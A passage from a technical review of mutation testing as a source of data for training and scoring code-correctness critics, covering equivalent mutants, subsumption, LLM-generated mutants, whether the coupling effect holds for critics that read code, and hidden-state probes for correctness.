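Some mutants will remain undecided whatever the filter, but someone building a critic's dataset does not have to label them. Baldwin and Sayward already wanted their tool to report when it could not decide. The builder can label a mutant buggy if there is a counterexample and correct if there is a proof of equivalence, and can leave out the rest or send them to a person. The labels will then be right, though the subtlest bugs will still be scarce in the data.

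The choice of mutants for scoring a critic must not depend on that critic's own verdicts. A mutant that several critics accepted could well be equivalent, but dropping mutants for that reason also removes the bugs that all of those critics missed, which raises their scores. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automatic checks for the work of AI agents, likewise holds that for any check under evaluation, researchers should judge equivalence against the specification, not by what the check noticed.

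### When the original is the wrong standard

Comparing a mutant with the original is only a substitute for comparing it with the task, and the two can disagree. Suppose the task is to return the position of the largest number, and the original keeps the first position in a tie:

```python
def position_of_largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i] > xs[best]:
            best = i
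    return best
```

Changing `>` to `>=` makes the function keep the last position instead. On [2, 2], the original returns 0 and the mutant returns 1, so the mutant is not equivalent, and a test that expects 0 kills it. But if the task description doesn't say how to handle ties, both answers are right, and a critic given the description should accept the mutant. Keeping only killed mutants doesn't filter this one out, so someone has to check whether the failing test requires more than the task does.

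The original program can also be faulty, as the textbook line-ending converter was. Suppose a data set contains `max([0] + xs)` as its correct solution because none of the tests uses a list of only negative numbers. One of PyTation's operators removes an element from a list. Applied to this line, it produces `max([] + xs)`, which fixes the bug and works for every non-empty list.

If a tool then generates more inputs and treats the original's outputs as correct, it will eventually include a list such as [−1, −2]. The original returns 0 and the mutant returns −1, so the tool records the mutant as killed. It has now labeled the faulty original "correct" and the correct mutant "buggy", with a counterexample that appears to prove it. Further comparison with the original cannot reveal the error, but a second, independently written solution or tests based on the task description probably would.

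### Equivalent mutants as correct examples

Equivalent mutants labeled "correct" could also be useful to a critic. In the usual data, every correct program is as its author wrote it and every buggy program has been altered by a mutation tool. A critic can then score perfectly by recognizing altered code, even if it doesn't understand what the code does. If equivalent mutants were added, altered code would no longer always be buggy. With 100 originals, 100 killed mutants and 100 equivalent mutants, a critic that rejected all altered code would be wrong about half of the programs it rejected.

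Such examples are scarce but obtainable. If 3 percent of mutants are equivalent and simple rules can prove 29 percent of those equivalent, then 1,000 mutants yield about nine proven examples, compared with perhaps 800 killed mutants. The Java and C pairs that Shu and colleagues used include about 1,400 labeled equivalent mutants, and Kushigian and colleagues found thousands more with their rules. A tool could also make harmless changes on purpose, such as turning `x > best` into `best < x`. Meta's comment-only mutants could also test whether a critic wrongly flags correct code because a comment labels it as buggy.

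Using equivalent mutants as examples of correct code has two drawbacks. First, the ones that a tool can prove equivalent follow a few patterns, such as changes to initial values that the program never reads. A critic might learn those patterns as exceptions and still reject other code that looks altered. Second, some equivalent mutants are poor code. For example, removing a shortcut leaves the results unchanged but makes the program slower, and a human reviewer might rightly object. The label "correct" would then fit only a critic meant to judge results.

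No published study appears to have trained or tested a critic with proven equivalent mutants as its correct examples. The models in the study by Shu and colleagues learned from equivalent mutants, but they saw the original program next to each one, which a critic normally does not. Ribeiro and colleagues also used changes that preserve behavior, but applied them to killed mutants. They had a language model rewrite the mutants so that variable names and length would not reveal the bug, and kept 10,847 rewrites that failed in the same way as before. All of these rewrites are still faulty, so the data contains no altered program that a critic should accept.

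## Which mutants are worth keeping, and do language models write better ones?

Even without equivalent mutants, a large set of mutants may contain few distinct bugs. Google's comparison operator can change `x > best` in `largest` to `x < best`, `x <= best`, `x >= best`, true or false. The first two make the function return the smallest number, and the third is equivalent to the original. Changing the condition to true makes the function return the last number. Changing it to false makes it return the first, as does deleting the update. Counting that deletion, the five non-equivalent changes produce only three different bugs.

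### Subsumption

Testers describe this redundancy as subsumption. *Mutant reduction evaluation* (2021) defines mutant A as subsuming mutant B if some test kills A and every possible test that kills A also kills B. The table shows which tests kill the four non-equivalent mutants of `largest` from the earlier example.

| Mutant | [1, 2, 3] | [2, 1] | [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x < best` | killed | killed | killed |
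| the update is deleted | killed | survives | killed |
| `xs[2:]` | survives | survives | killed |
| `xs[1]` | survives | killed | survives |

Only [1, 2] kills the `xs[2:]` mutant, and it also kills the first two mutants, so `xs[2:]` subsumes both. No other mutant subsumes `xs[2:]` or `xs[1]`. Tests that kill these two kill all four, so the first two mutants are redundant for a tester.

Redundant mutants distort the mutation score. The test [1, 2, 3] scores 50 percent because it kills two of the four mutants, but it kills neither of the two that matter. The same problem affects selective mutation, in which a tester saves time by keeping only a few operators and hopes that tests for their mutants will kill the others too. A tester who kept only the deletion operator could stop after [1, 2, 3]. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) reports that Kurtz and colleagues compared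 such strategies and found that the strategies performed poorly once redundant mutants no longer counted towards the score.

Subsumption can change when the tests change. On the three tests above, `xs[1]` subsumes `x < best`. Adding the list [5] as a test breaks this relation, because it crashes the `xs[1]` mutant while the `x < best` mutant correctly returns 5. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) therefore distinguishes true subsumption, which covers every possible input, from dynamic subsumption, which covers a given set of tests. No procedure can determine true subsumption in general, as *Cerebro* (2021) points out. Dynamic subsumption requires running every mutant on every test. That doesn't help a tester who wants to save time, but someone building data for a critic runs the tests anyway and only has to continue past the first failure.

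The number of tests also limits how many distinct mutants a tool can identify. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* gives the largest possible size of a set in which no mutant subsumes another, for n tests:

maximum size = n! ÷ (⌊n/2⌋! × ⌈n/2⌉!)

The brackets mean rounding n/2 down and up. With three tests there can be at most three such mutants, and with five tests at most ten, even if the tool produces thousands.

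### Redundancy in a critic's data

A mutant that is redundant for a tester may still be useful for other purposes. *Assertion Inferring Mutants* (2023) uses mutants to infer assertions, which are statements that must hold at some point in a program. Keeping only the subsuming mutants lost almost half of the assertions. A code critic may also benefit from seeing both a reversed comparison and a missing update, although one test kills both. The better candidates for removal are mutants alike in both text and behavior, such as `x < best` and `x <= best`.

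Near-duplicates make a test set look larger than it is, because a critic that understands one mutant of a program will probably understand its siblings. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. For N mutants, with k from each program and a correlation of ρ between a critic's results on two mutants of the same program, it is:

effective size = N ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 mutants, ten from each of 100 programs, and ρ is 0.5. Its effective size is about 182. If a critic detects 80 percent of the bugs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 independent bugs. Adding new programs therefore improves the measurement more than adding mutants of the same programs.

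Common operators can also dominate the result. Deletion produced 68 percent of Google's mutants. On data with that mix, a critic that caught 95 percent of deletions and 40 percent of everything else would score 77 percent. If each of Google's five operators counted equally, the same critic would score 51 percent. Reporting a score for each operator or limiting how many mutants each one contributes avoids the problem.

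The most serious mistake is to divide one program's mutants between the training and test sets. If a program has ten mutants and a builder randomly assigns 80 percent of all mutants to training, the chance that a test mutant has no other mutant of the same program in training is about one in two million. The critic could then memorize what the original program looks like and flag any departure from it. All versions of a program, including the original, belong in the same set.

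### Behaving like a real fault without looking like one

Many researchers have tried to make mutants resemble real faults more closely, usually in their text. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, tested whether this also makes them behave more like real faults. They used 592 faults from 15 Java projects and four tools that work in different ways:

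- PIT applies fixed rules.
- IBIR reverses patterns that repair tools use to fix bugs.
- DeepMutation is a neural network trained on about 787,000 bug fixes.
- µBERT hides one piece of the code at a time and has a small language model fill the gap.

They measured similarity of text with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many short sequences of tokens two texts share. For behavior they used the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that fail:

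similarity = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the fault × tests that fail on the mutant)

Suppose two tests fail on the real fault. A mutant that fails exactly those two tests scores 1. If it also fails a third test, it scores 2 ÷ √(2 × 3), or 0.82. If it fails only one of the two, plus one other test, it scores 0.5.

Similarity in text and similarity in behavior were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.1. Ojdanic and colleagues sorted the mutants into four groups, from least to most similar in text. The groups contained a mutant with a behavior score of 1 for 55, 56, 53 and 58 percent of the faults, respectively. Across all four groups, 417 of the 592 faults had such a mutant.

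BLEU may have been too coarse a measure of textual similarity to reveal a relationship with behavior. The mutants that behaved most like the fault, those that behaved least like it and a random sample all averaged about 0.95. A small edit leaves most of a Java class unchanged, so nearly every mutant scores as similar to the faulty version, whether or not the edit resembles the mistake. The results do show that a mutant can reproduce a fault's behavior without copying its text.

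In one of the paper's examples, a Java method should check whether a value exists before using it, and the real fault is that the check is missing. PIT instead replaces the condition with `true`, so the program always uses the value. The two faulty programs behave identically, so a test suite cannot distinguish them, but they look very different to a reader. A condition that is always true looks suspicious in itself, whereas noticing a missing check requires knowing that the value might not exist.

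The appearance of mutants therefore matters to someone training a critic, though a tester can ignore it. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about learned bug detectors, which look for patterns in the code rather than inputs that trigger a failure. The paper's tool, BugFarm, finds the lines that get the least attention from a model, as measured by its internal weights, and asks a language model to put bugs there. Detectors missed these bugs more often than those from µBERT and from LEAM, a model trained on real bugs. A repair model fixed 28 percent of BugFarm's bugs, 36 percent of LEAM's and 49 percent of µBERT's. BugFarm's bugs are good for exposing a detector's weaknesses, but programmers' mistakes do not necessarily fall on the lines that get the least attention.

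### Model-written mutants against 851 real bugs

*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of rules with language models. It covers models up to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. The researchers generated more than 700,000 mutants of the fixed versions of 851 buggy Java programs. Of the bugs, 605 came from Defects4J and 246 from ConDefects, a collection of programming contest submissions recent enough that most of the models could not have seen them in training.

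The researchers tested three ways of prompting. BugFarm specifies which lines the model should change. LLMorpheus cuts out a fragment of code and has the model write a faulty replacement. LLMut, the researchers' own prompt, gives the model the whole function and six examples of real bugs, and has it write one mutant per line. The table compares these with PIT and Major, the two rule-based tools. "Bugs detected" is the share of real bugs for which a test that exposes the bug also kills at least one mutant. "Coupled" is the share of mutants that such a test kills.

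| Method | Mutants | Bugs detected | Coupled | Killed by any test | Average Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 340,728 | 40% | 24% | 54% | 0.23 |
| Major | 20,831 | 67% | 39% | 52% | 0.36 |
| BugFarm, DeepSeek-V3 | 13,896 | 59% | 48% | 79% | 0.18 |
| LLMorpheus, DeepSeek-V3 | 21,356 | 69% | 52% | 76% | 0.26 |
| LLMut, GPT-4o | 31,945 | 90% | 51% | 74% | 0.56 |
| LLMut, DeepSeek-V3 | 33,596 | 91% | 51% | 75% | 0.60 |

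The paper's main result is that language models detected, on average, 1.75 times as many bugs as rule-based tools. The average weights each tool by its number of mutants, so the rule-based figure comes almost entirely from PIT, which produced 16 times as many mutants as Major. The gap is smaller between the best model, which detected 91 percent of the bugs, and Major, which detected 67 percent.

PIT's result also looks unusually low. PIT detected 36 percent of the Defects4J bugs, whereas Ojdanic and colleagues, using a stricter standard, found a PIT mutant that failed exactly the same tests as the fault for 65 percent of the faults on which they could run the tool. But they had more than five times as many PIT mutants per fault, which gave them more chances to find a match. Making more mutants may also have helped LLMut against Major.

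The coupling rate, which depends less on the number of mutants, also favors the models. But tests killed about three-quarters of the model-written mutants and only half of Major's, and a surviving mutant cannot count as coupled. For a critic dataset that keeps only killed mutants, the relevant rate is the "coupled" column divided by the "killed" column, which is 75 percent for Major and 68 percent for LLMut with DeepSeek-V3. Exact matches, meaning mutants that failed all the tests exposing the bug and no others, made up 10 percent of mutants for Major, 7 percent for LLMut with GPT-4o and 11 percent for LLMut with DeepSeek-V3.

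The models' clearest advantage was variety. Apart from deletions, Major's mutants introduced only two new types of syntax into the code, while those LLMut generated with DeepSeek-V3 introduced 49. About 90 percent of the DeepSeek-V3 mutants were still within two edits of the original syntax tree, compared with 97 percent of Major's.

Subsumption shows whether faults behave differently, which counting types of syntax cannot do. Hamidi and colleagues tested it on the programs that GPT-3.5 wrote from altered task descriptions. µBERT's mutants did not subsume 55 percent of these programs, so tests written to catch µBERT's mutants could miss them. The sample was only 29 small problems, but the result suggests that misreading a task adds faults that small code edits do not cover.

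### Better examples for the model

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, tried to improve LLMut with a system called SMART. It splits a function at its loops and conditions and generates mutants for each piece separately. It searches 130,000 real Java bugs for the six most similar to each piece and includes them in the prompt as examples. The researchers also trained open models on 13,760 mutants that tests for real bugs had killed. These mutants came from two Defects4J projects, which they left out of the evaluation. This is a stricter separation than dividing by program.

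In one case, SMART found a real bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns. The model then changed a call that counts the rows of a data set into one that counts its columns. General-purpose operators rarely make this kind of change, because it requires knowing that the two methods are easy to confuse.

On 1,991 bugs, the average detection rate was 93 percent for SMART, 58 percent for LLMut and 32 percent for LLMorpheus. Their average coupling rates hardly differed, at 55, 53 and 52 percent. Much of the gap in detection comes from the number of mutants, because models often returned fewer than the prompt requested. With GPT-4o, LLMut produced 14 percent of the requested mutants for the Defects4J bugs and detected 30 percent of the bugs. In the 2024 study, LLMut had produced about four times as many mutants per bug and detected 92 percent of the Defects4J bugs.

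The fairest comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B, where both methods produced about 23,000 mutants for Defects4J. SMART detected 93 percent of the bugs and LLMut 78 percent, and their coupling rates were 43 and 37 percent. So SMART makes better mutants, but the improvement is smaller than the averages suggest. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to dividing the function into pieces, and less to the retrieved examples. They did not include any rule-based tools.

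### Bugs that pass the basic tests

Another approach is to show the model the tests and ask for a bug they miss. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, did this for the Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP. The model received the task, the correct solution and the basic tests (about eight per problem in HumanEval and three in MBPP). It had to find something the tests did not check, plan a small change and work through each test by hand to make sure the mutant would pass. The researchers then ran the mutant on a much larger set of hidden tests. A mutant succeeded if it passed all the basic tests and failed at least one hidden test.

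| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the tests | 144 of 164 (88%) | 299 of 378 (79%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests | 20 of 164 (12%) | 87 of 378 (23%) |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 126 of 2,841 (4%) | 195 of 3,427 (6%) |

Adding unit tests to the LLMut prompt did not help in the 2024 study. Kiele and colleagues suggest that tests help when the model is told to evade them. Telling the model why an attempt failed and allowing up to three attempts raised its HumanEval success rate to 98 percent with the tests and 84 percent without them.

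Mutmut, the rule-based tool, had 126 successes on HumanEval, not far below Gemini's 144, so its percentages understate how well it did. Someone with a large set of tests could obtain many such bugs by generating every possible mutant and filtering them. Gemini's bugs were not clearly subtler than mutmut's. The median bug failed roughly 10 to 30 percent of the additional tests, and the researchers could not establish a difference between the two tools.

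Another 65 of Gemini's mutants passed even the larger set of tests. One of the researchers inspected them and judged that 49 were real bugs, 9 were equivalent to the original and 7 depended on an ambiguity in the task. One of the real bugs, in a program that counts how often one string occurs in another, survived because no test used an empty string. A builder who kept only killed mutants would have discarded all 49 real bugs. The share of real bugs may be lower among other survivors, since these came from a strong model trying to evade the tests.

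### Operators taken from real Python bugs

Rules can also be made more realistic without a language model. The seven PyTation operators, for example, reverse common bug fixes. The table shows simplified examples of these operators and the real bugs Alimadadi and Gharachorlu use to illustrate them.

| Operator | Before | After | Real bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an optional argument | `open(f, encoding='utf-8')` | `open(f)` | GPT-2 code crashed on Windows |
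| Remove a conversion | `dict(data)` | `data` | Home Assistant could not store an event |
| Remove an element | `[a, b, c]` | `[a, c]` | Deep Graph Library code expected two lists and received three |
| Remove part of a condition | `if a and b:` | `if a:` | Ansible skipped a download although the file was missing |
| Change an attribute | `obj.first` | `obj.second` | Modin code had `randomState` for `RandomState` |
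| Remove an attribute | `self.model.get()` | `self.get()` | Electrum crashed when exporting a user's history |
| Remove a method call | `versions.public()` | `versions` | Read the Docs sent users to private pages |

The Read the Docs bug is a good exercise for a critic. The code without `public()` looks normal and runs without an error, so a critic has to know that users may see only public pages to catch the bug. The Electrum and Modin bugs are easier to catch because the faulty code uses a name that does not exist, so the program crashes when it reaches that line.

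PyTation's operators imitate the kind of mistake but not its cause. The Modin programmer confused two spellings of one name, whereas PyTation replaces an attribute with another attribute of the same object, chosen at random. On 13 Python projects, PyTation's mutants behaved differently from those of Cosmic Ray, a general-purpose tool, and needed different tests to kill them. PyTation's operators are therefore a useful addition to general ones, although the comparison does not show how closely their mutants match real faults.

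### The price of a model-written mutant

Rule-based tools produce valid code more reliably than language models. In the 2024 study, 97 percent of Major's mutants compiled, compared with 76 percent of those LLMut generated with GPT-4o. Another 8 percent of LLMut's mutants were copies of the original code or of each other. This makes little difference to a builder who keeps only killed mutants, because tests kill a larger share of LLMut's valid mutants than of Major's. By the study's figures, tests kill about 51 of every 100 mutants generated by either method.

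Java's compiler removes invalid mutants, but in Python some of them would enter the data. In a sample from GPT models, the most common error, at 27 percent, was calling a method that does not exist. Python reports this error only when it reaches the call, so these mutants count as killed but are easy to spot, like the type errors described earlier.

Model-written mutants may also be equivalent more often. In samples of about 96 mutants per method, 1 to 2 percent of the mutants from rule-based tools were equivalent, compared with 3 to 6 percent of those from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The samples are too small to measure the difference precisely.

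Language models generate mutants more slowly than PIT, but the cost is modest for short functions. PIT took 0.02 seconds per mutant, and LLMut with GPT-4o took 1.3 seconds. LLMut's roughly 32,000 GPT-4o mutants used 6.2 million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $62, or about a fifth of a cent per mutant. SMART uses about six times as many tokens per function as LLMut because it queries the model once for each piece. Training SMART's smallest Qwen model, with seven billion parameters, took about four hours, and training its largest, with 32 billion, took 21 hours.

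The time it takes to produce a bug also depends on how many mutants are usable. Kiele and colleagues calculated that GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took 37 seconds for each successful HumanEval bug, while mutmut took 54 seconds because most of its mutants were unusable.

A less visible drawback is that the data reflects the kinds of bugs the generating model tends to write. With the LLMut prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made similar changes. For both models, about 45 percent of the new syntax was fixed values, such as `true` in place of a comparison, and about 16 percent was arithmetic or comparison expressions. The shared prompt may explain some of this similarity, but using models from two companies was not enough to produce a different mix of bugs. Kiele and colleagues' prompt forbids arbitrary "magic numbers", which a model could use to evade the tests by making the program fail on one odd input.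 Such a bug would pass every automatic check for a valid mutant, although a programmer would be unlikely to write it.

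## Does the coupling effect hold for a critic that only reads the code?

Whether a test kills a mutant depends only on how the original program and the mutant behave, not on their text. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* expresses this with a function d(t, p, q), which is 1 if programs p and q behave differently on test t and 0 if they don't. A test t kills a mutant m of program p when d(t, p, m) = 1.

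A critic that reads code depends on something else:

verdict = c(task description, program text)

Two programs that behave alike can have very different texts, so a critic can accept one and reject the other. Suppose a tool deletes the update in `largest`. Python does not allow an empty `if`, so the tool leaves the word `pass`, which does nothing:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
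        if x > best:
            pass
    return best
```

Now suppose a programmer forgets most of the task and writes this:

```python
def largest(xs):
    return xs[0]
```

Both functions return the first number of every list, so no test can tell them apart. But only the mutant contains a visible clue, a condition that has no effect. Any capable model would reject both, but in a long program it might notice the useless condition and overlook the missing loop.

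Critics change their verdicts even when the code's text changes but its behavior doesn't. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) started from 332 correct programs that both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had accepted. The researchers rewrote each one without changing its behavior, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4 then rejected 21 percent of the rewritten Java programs and 36 percent of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because some of the original acceptances were probably lucky.

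Comments also affect a critic's verdicts. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added the comment "correct code" to faulty Python programs, and the share that GPT-4o rejected fell from 63 to 51 percent. When comments misdescribed the task, the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 87 to 60 percent.

### The step with no counterpart

Someone building data for a critic can rely on the coupling effect only if a critic that flags simple mutants will also flag most complex real faults.

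The masking argument of Gopinath and colleagues supports part of the corresponding claim for tests, since a second fault in a later step rarely cancels the first. The argument works because the test's input stays the same, so the first step still produces the same wrong value.

A critic that only reads the code has no fixed input and no wrong value to follow through the program. When the code changes, it reads the new version and judges it again.

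| | Test | Critic that reads |
|---|---|---|
| What reveals the simple fault | An input that gives a wrong result | A clue in the text |
| What stays the same in a more complex fault | The input and the first wrong value | Possibly nothing |
| What hides the fault | A change that restores the right result | Any change that removes the clue |

Reading the code can reveal some faults that tests miss. The second-order mutant of `largest` that starts from `xs[1]` passes all three of the original tests, but `xs[1]` is still in the code for a critic that has learned to flag it. Critics might therefore handle combinations of mutants well, since a second change elsewhere usually leaves the first one visible. However, most real faults are not combinations of mutants and may contain none of the clues that mutants do.

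Critics differ less from tests if they work out what the code does on particular inputs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that frontier models predict the outputs of programs in published benchmarks with over 99 percent accuracy. Most models also handled rewrites that preserve a program's meaning well, although some frontier models did worse when the inputs changed. A critic that traces execution this reliably resembles a test, but it still has to choose an input that exposes the flaw and work out the correct output from the task description.

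### Clues that have little to do with behavior

Mutation operators often leave traces that a critic can recognize without understanding the program, such as a condition that is always true. Replacing a constant can break a familiar idiom, such as starting a search at the first element. Deleting a statement can leave a variable that the program sets but never uses. *μBERT* (2022) describes much of the code that rule-based operators produce as unnatural, meaning a competent programmer would be unlikely to write it.

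It is reasonable to suspect odd-looking code. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that code to which a statistical language model assigns low probability is more likely to be part of a later bug fix, and that fixing buggy code tends to make it more predictable. Ranking code by improbability was about as efficient for finding defects as two standard bug-finding tools.

But how odd a program looks doesn't reliably show how badly it fails. The `x < best` mutant of `largest` is wrong on nearly every list, and all three tests kill it. Its code still looks ordinary, because programmers normally find the smallest number this way. Only the function's name and the task description show that it is wrong. The `xs[1]` mutant looks stranger, but it is right much more often and only one test kills it. A critic that relied on oddness would miss the `x < best` mutant, which is the one that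 tests catch most easily.

GPT-4's verdicts fit this concern. In the same study as the harmless rewrites, the researchers made one mutant from each of the 332 accepted programs, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each rejected at least 88 percent of them. But GPT-4 accepted 50 percent of the faulty Java programs written by language models and 35 percent of the faulty Python ones. The comparison is biased toward a high rejection rate for mutants, because they came only from programs that both models had already judged correctly. GPT-4's readiness to reject harmless rewrites also suggests that it would have rejected some mutants even without detecting the bug.

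Detectors trained for a single kind of flaw can also depend on the wrong clues. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, edited code to remove the feature that made it vulnerable to attack. Five detectors still classified the code as vulnerable after an average of about 84 percent of these edits.

An older experiment shows that a real fault can be as simple as a mutant and still be harder to find by reading. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) trained a small model on programs in which a tool had replaced one variable with another. The model was almost perfect on new bugs of this kind. When it was tested on real bugs from GitHub instead, precision fell by 7 percent and recall by 56 percent. The real bugs were also single wrong variables, so their size cannot explain the drop. A likely reason is that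 programmers confuse variables in particular places, whereas the tool chose places at random.

### Looking for correctness inside a model

Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to testing the claim for language models. They examined the numbers a model computes while reading a program, rather than asking it for a verdict, to see whether mutants reveal a general signal of correctness.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The researchers took the hidden states for many correct and many faulty programs and calculated:

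direction = average for correct programs − average for faulty programs

A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along this direction. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for correct programs and (1, 1) for faulty ones. The direction would be their difference, (2, 0), so only the first number would affect the score. A program at (2.5, 4) would score 2.5, and one at (1.5, 4) would score 1.5 and look less likely to be correct. This process does not train the language model.

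The researchers used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, CodeLlama, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They calculated some directions from correct solutions paired with language models' failed attempts at the same tasks, and others from correct solutions paired with killed mutants. They averaged the results over the models and over several ways of writing the prompt and reading the hidden states.

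They then tested whether the direction could separate correct solutions from their mutants on tasks not used to derive it, and whether it could pick the correct program from four independent attempts at one task.

| Source of the direction | Unseen mutant pairs | One of four, BigCodeBench | One of four, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts, same benchmark as the test | not tested | 56.7% | 52.8% |
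| MBPP+, a different set of tasks | not tested | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Mutants of BigCodeBench solutions | 83.3% | 19.6% | 29.8% |
| Mutants of HumanEval solutions | 71.6% | 22.2% | 47.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The first two columns of results have different chance levels: 50 percent for choosing between two programs and 25 percent for choosing among four. If scores for correct and faulty programs followed bell curves of equal width, a direction that scored the correct program higher in 83.3 percent of pairs would pick the correct program from four about two-thirds of the time. On real attempts at BigCodeBench problems, the direction from mutants picked the correct program only 19.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Results for the four models ranged from 17.5 to 22.7 percent.

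On HumanEval, the direction from mutants did only 5.2 percentage points worse on average than the one from failed attempts, and slightly better than the one from MBPP+. Results varied widely between models, from 38 percent for CodeLlama to 61 percent for Qwen.

Neither malformed mutants nor too few mutants explains the BigCodeBench failure. The direction separated unseen pairs well, which it could not have done if the mutants had been too malformed to learn from. Using every mutant instead of one per task raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 85.9 percent, but accuracy on real attempts stayed at 19.1 percent.

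Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether the direction depended on superficial details. Adding their rewritten mutants, which contain the same faults under different names and structure, barely changed accuracy on real attempts, which was 19.0 percent on BigCodeBench and 48.5 percent on HumanEval. They conclude that telling a solution from an altered copy of itself is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. A rewritten mutant still follows the correct solution's approach, whereas a failed attempt may use a different algorithm.

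### The choice of layer

Part of the failure came from using the wrong layer. Each layer gives its own direction, and the researchers had to choose one before the final test. For the mutant directions, they chose the layer that best separated another set of mutant pairs, but on BigCodeBench that layer was often a poor choice for judging real attempts.

| BigCodeBench, one of four | From mutants | From failed attempts |
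|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen on the same kind of data as the direction | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| Layer chosen on real attempts | 32.9% | 56.7% |
| Best layer in hindsight | 36.8% | 61.6% |

Choosing the layer on real attempts raised the result from 19.6 to 32.9 percent. The remaining 23.8-point gap to 56.7 percent reflects a worse direction. On HumanEval, choosing the layer on real attempts raised the result only from 47.6 to 48.6 percent.

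The same mistake is possible with a full critic. Someone who trains several versions and keeps the one with the best score on mutants may discard a version that is better at judging real code. A set of real errors too small for training could still help with that choice.

### From a direction to a trained critic

A direction is much simpler than a critic. It scores a program by adding up numbers with fixed weights, whereas training a critic can change how the model processes code. A critic may also reason at length before it answers. The result therefore shows that mutants can be a poor guide to a correctness signal that a small model already has, but it does not show that a larger model would learn nothing useful from them.

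But larger models do not make this kind of signal reliable. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested several methods, including one from Ribeiro's earlier work, on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, using the models' real attempts instead of mutants. They measured how often a correct program scored higher than a faulty one, where 0.5 is guessing. After a change of programming language, the methods scored between 0.67 and 0.81 when comparing programs from all tasks, but only 0.58 to 0.64 when comparing attempts at the same task. Much of the methods' apparent skill came from recognizing tasks that the model tends to fail.

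This makes Ribeiro and colleagues' result less surprising, because choosing among attempts at one task is hard for such methods even with realistic data. But it does not explain why the direction from mutants did so much worse than the direction from failed attempts.

The 56.7 percent figure may also be inflated. In the pairs behind it, the correct program was always the benchmark's own solution and the faulty one was always a model's attempt. A direction based on averages captures every consistent difference between the two groups, including style, so recognizing the benchmark's style would help whenever the correct candidate was the benchmark's own solution. The low result for MBPP+ is compatible with this, although those tasks also differ in other ways.

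Nobody has explained why the two benchmarks disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that task difficulty may matter. The models may also have memorized HumanEval's solutions, which have been public for years. A direction that measured familiarity would then detect both mutants and failed attempts, because both depart from the memorized solution. BigCodeBench is newer and its solutions are probably less familiar, so such a direction would work less well there.

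The mutants may also be part of the problem, because the tool's type checks did not ensure that each one was a mistake a programmer or a model might plausibly make. *DeepMutants* (2021) found that more realistic mutants, chosen to fit the surrounding code, trained better detectors of real bugs. Further training on ordinary inserted bugs sometimes undid the benefit. For misused variables, this training improved the detector's ability to locate inserted bugs by nearly 37 percent but reduced its ability to locate real ones by 8 percent.

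Ribeiro and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with mutants written by language models, which would help to separate the explanations. If these realistic one-line bugs transferred well to independent attempts, the old operators would be the problem. If they transferred poorly too, the more likely cause would be that every mutant is a near copy of a correct program.

### An experiment that would test the claim

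A direct test would use actual critics and ask whether those that catch a program's mutants also catch a real fault in the same task. For each task, researchers would collect a failed attempt by a language model and several mutants of a correct solution that fail the same tests as the attempt. Each critic would see one program at a time, without the original. The researchers would then calculate:

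P(flags the real fault | flags the mutants) − P(flags the real fault | misses a mutant)

A large positive difference would support coupling for critics. If the difference is near zero, a critic's success on mutants does not help predict whether it will find the real fault, even though the same tests expose both.

Critics would have to be compared on the same task. Otherwise an easy task, where every critic catches everything, could create a connection unrelated to coupling. The critics would also need to judge correct programs and harmless rewrites of them, because a critic that rejects everything would seem to show perfect coupling.

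To test whether the distance from the original matters, researchers could create a second group of mutants by repairing each failed attempt with as few edits as possible and mutating the repaired version. These mutants would share the attempt's algorithm and style, unlike mutants of the benchmark's solution. If critics' results on these mutants predicted their results on the real fault much better, the text around a bug would matter more to critics than the behavior the bug causes.

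Easy mutants would make the experiment uninformative. If a critic flagged the mutants in 90 percent of 500 tasks, it would miss them in only 50. The margin of error on the difference in detection rates between the two groups of tasks would then be about 14 percentage points, if those rates were around 50 percent. The experiment would need subtle mutants, many more tasks or a wide range of critics. The 127 tasks that Choi and colleagues used to compare repair rates would be a starting point, since they already include both inserted bugs and models' failed attempts.

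## What does a critic learn when it is trained on mutants?

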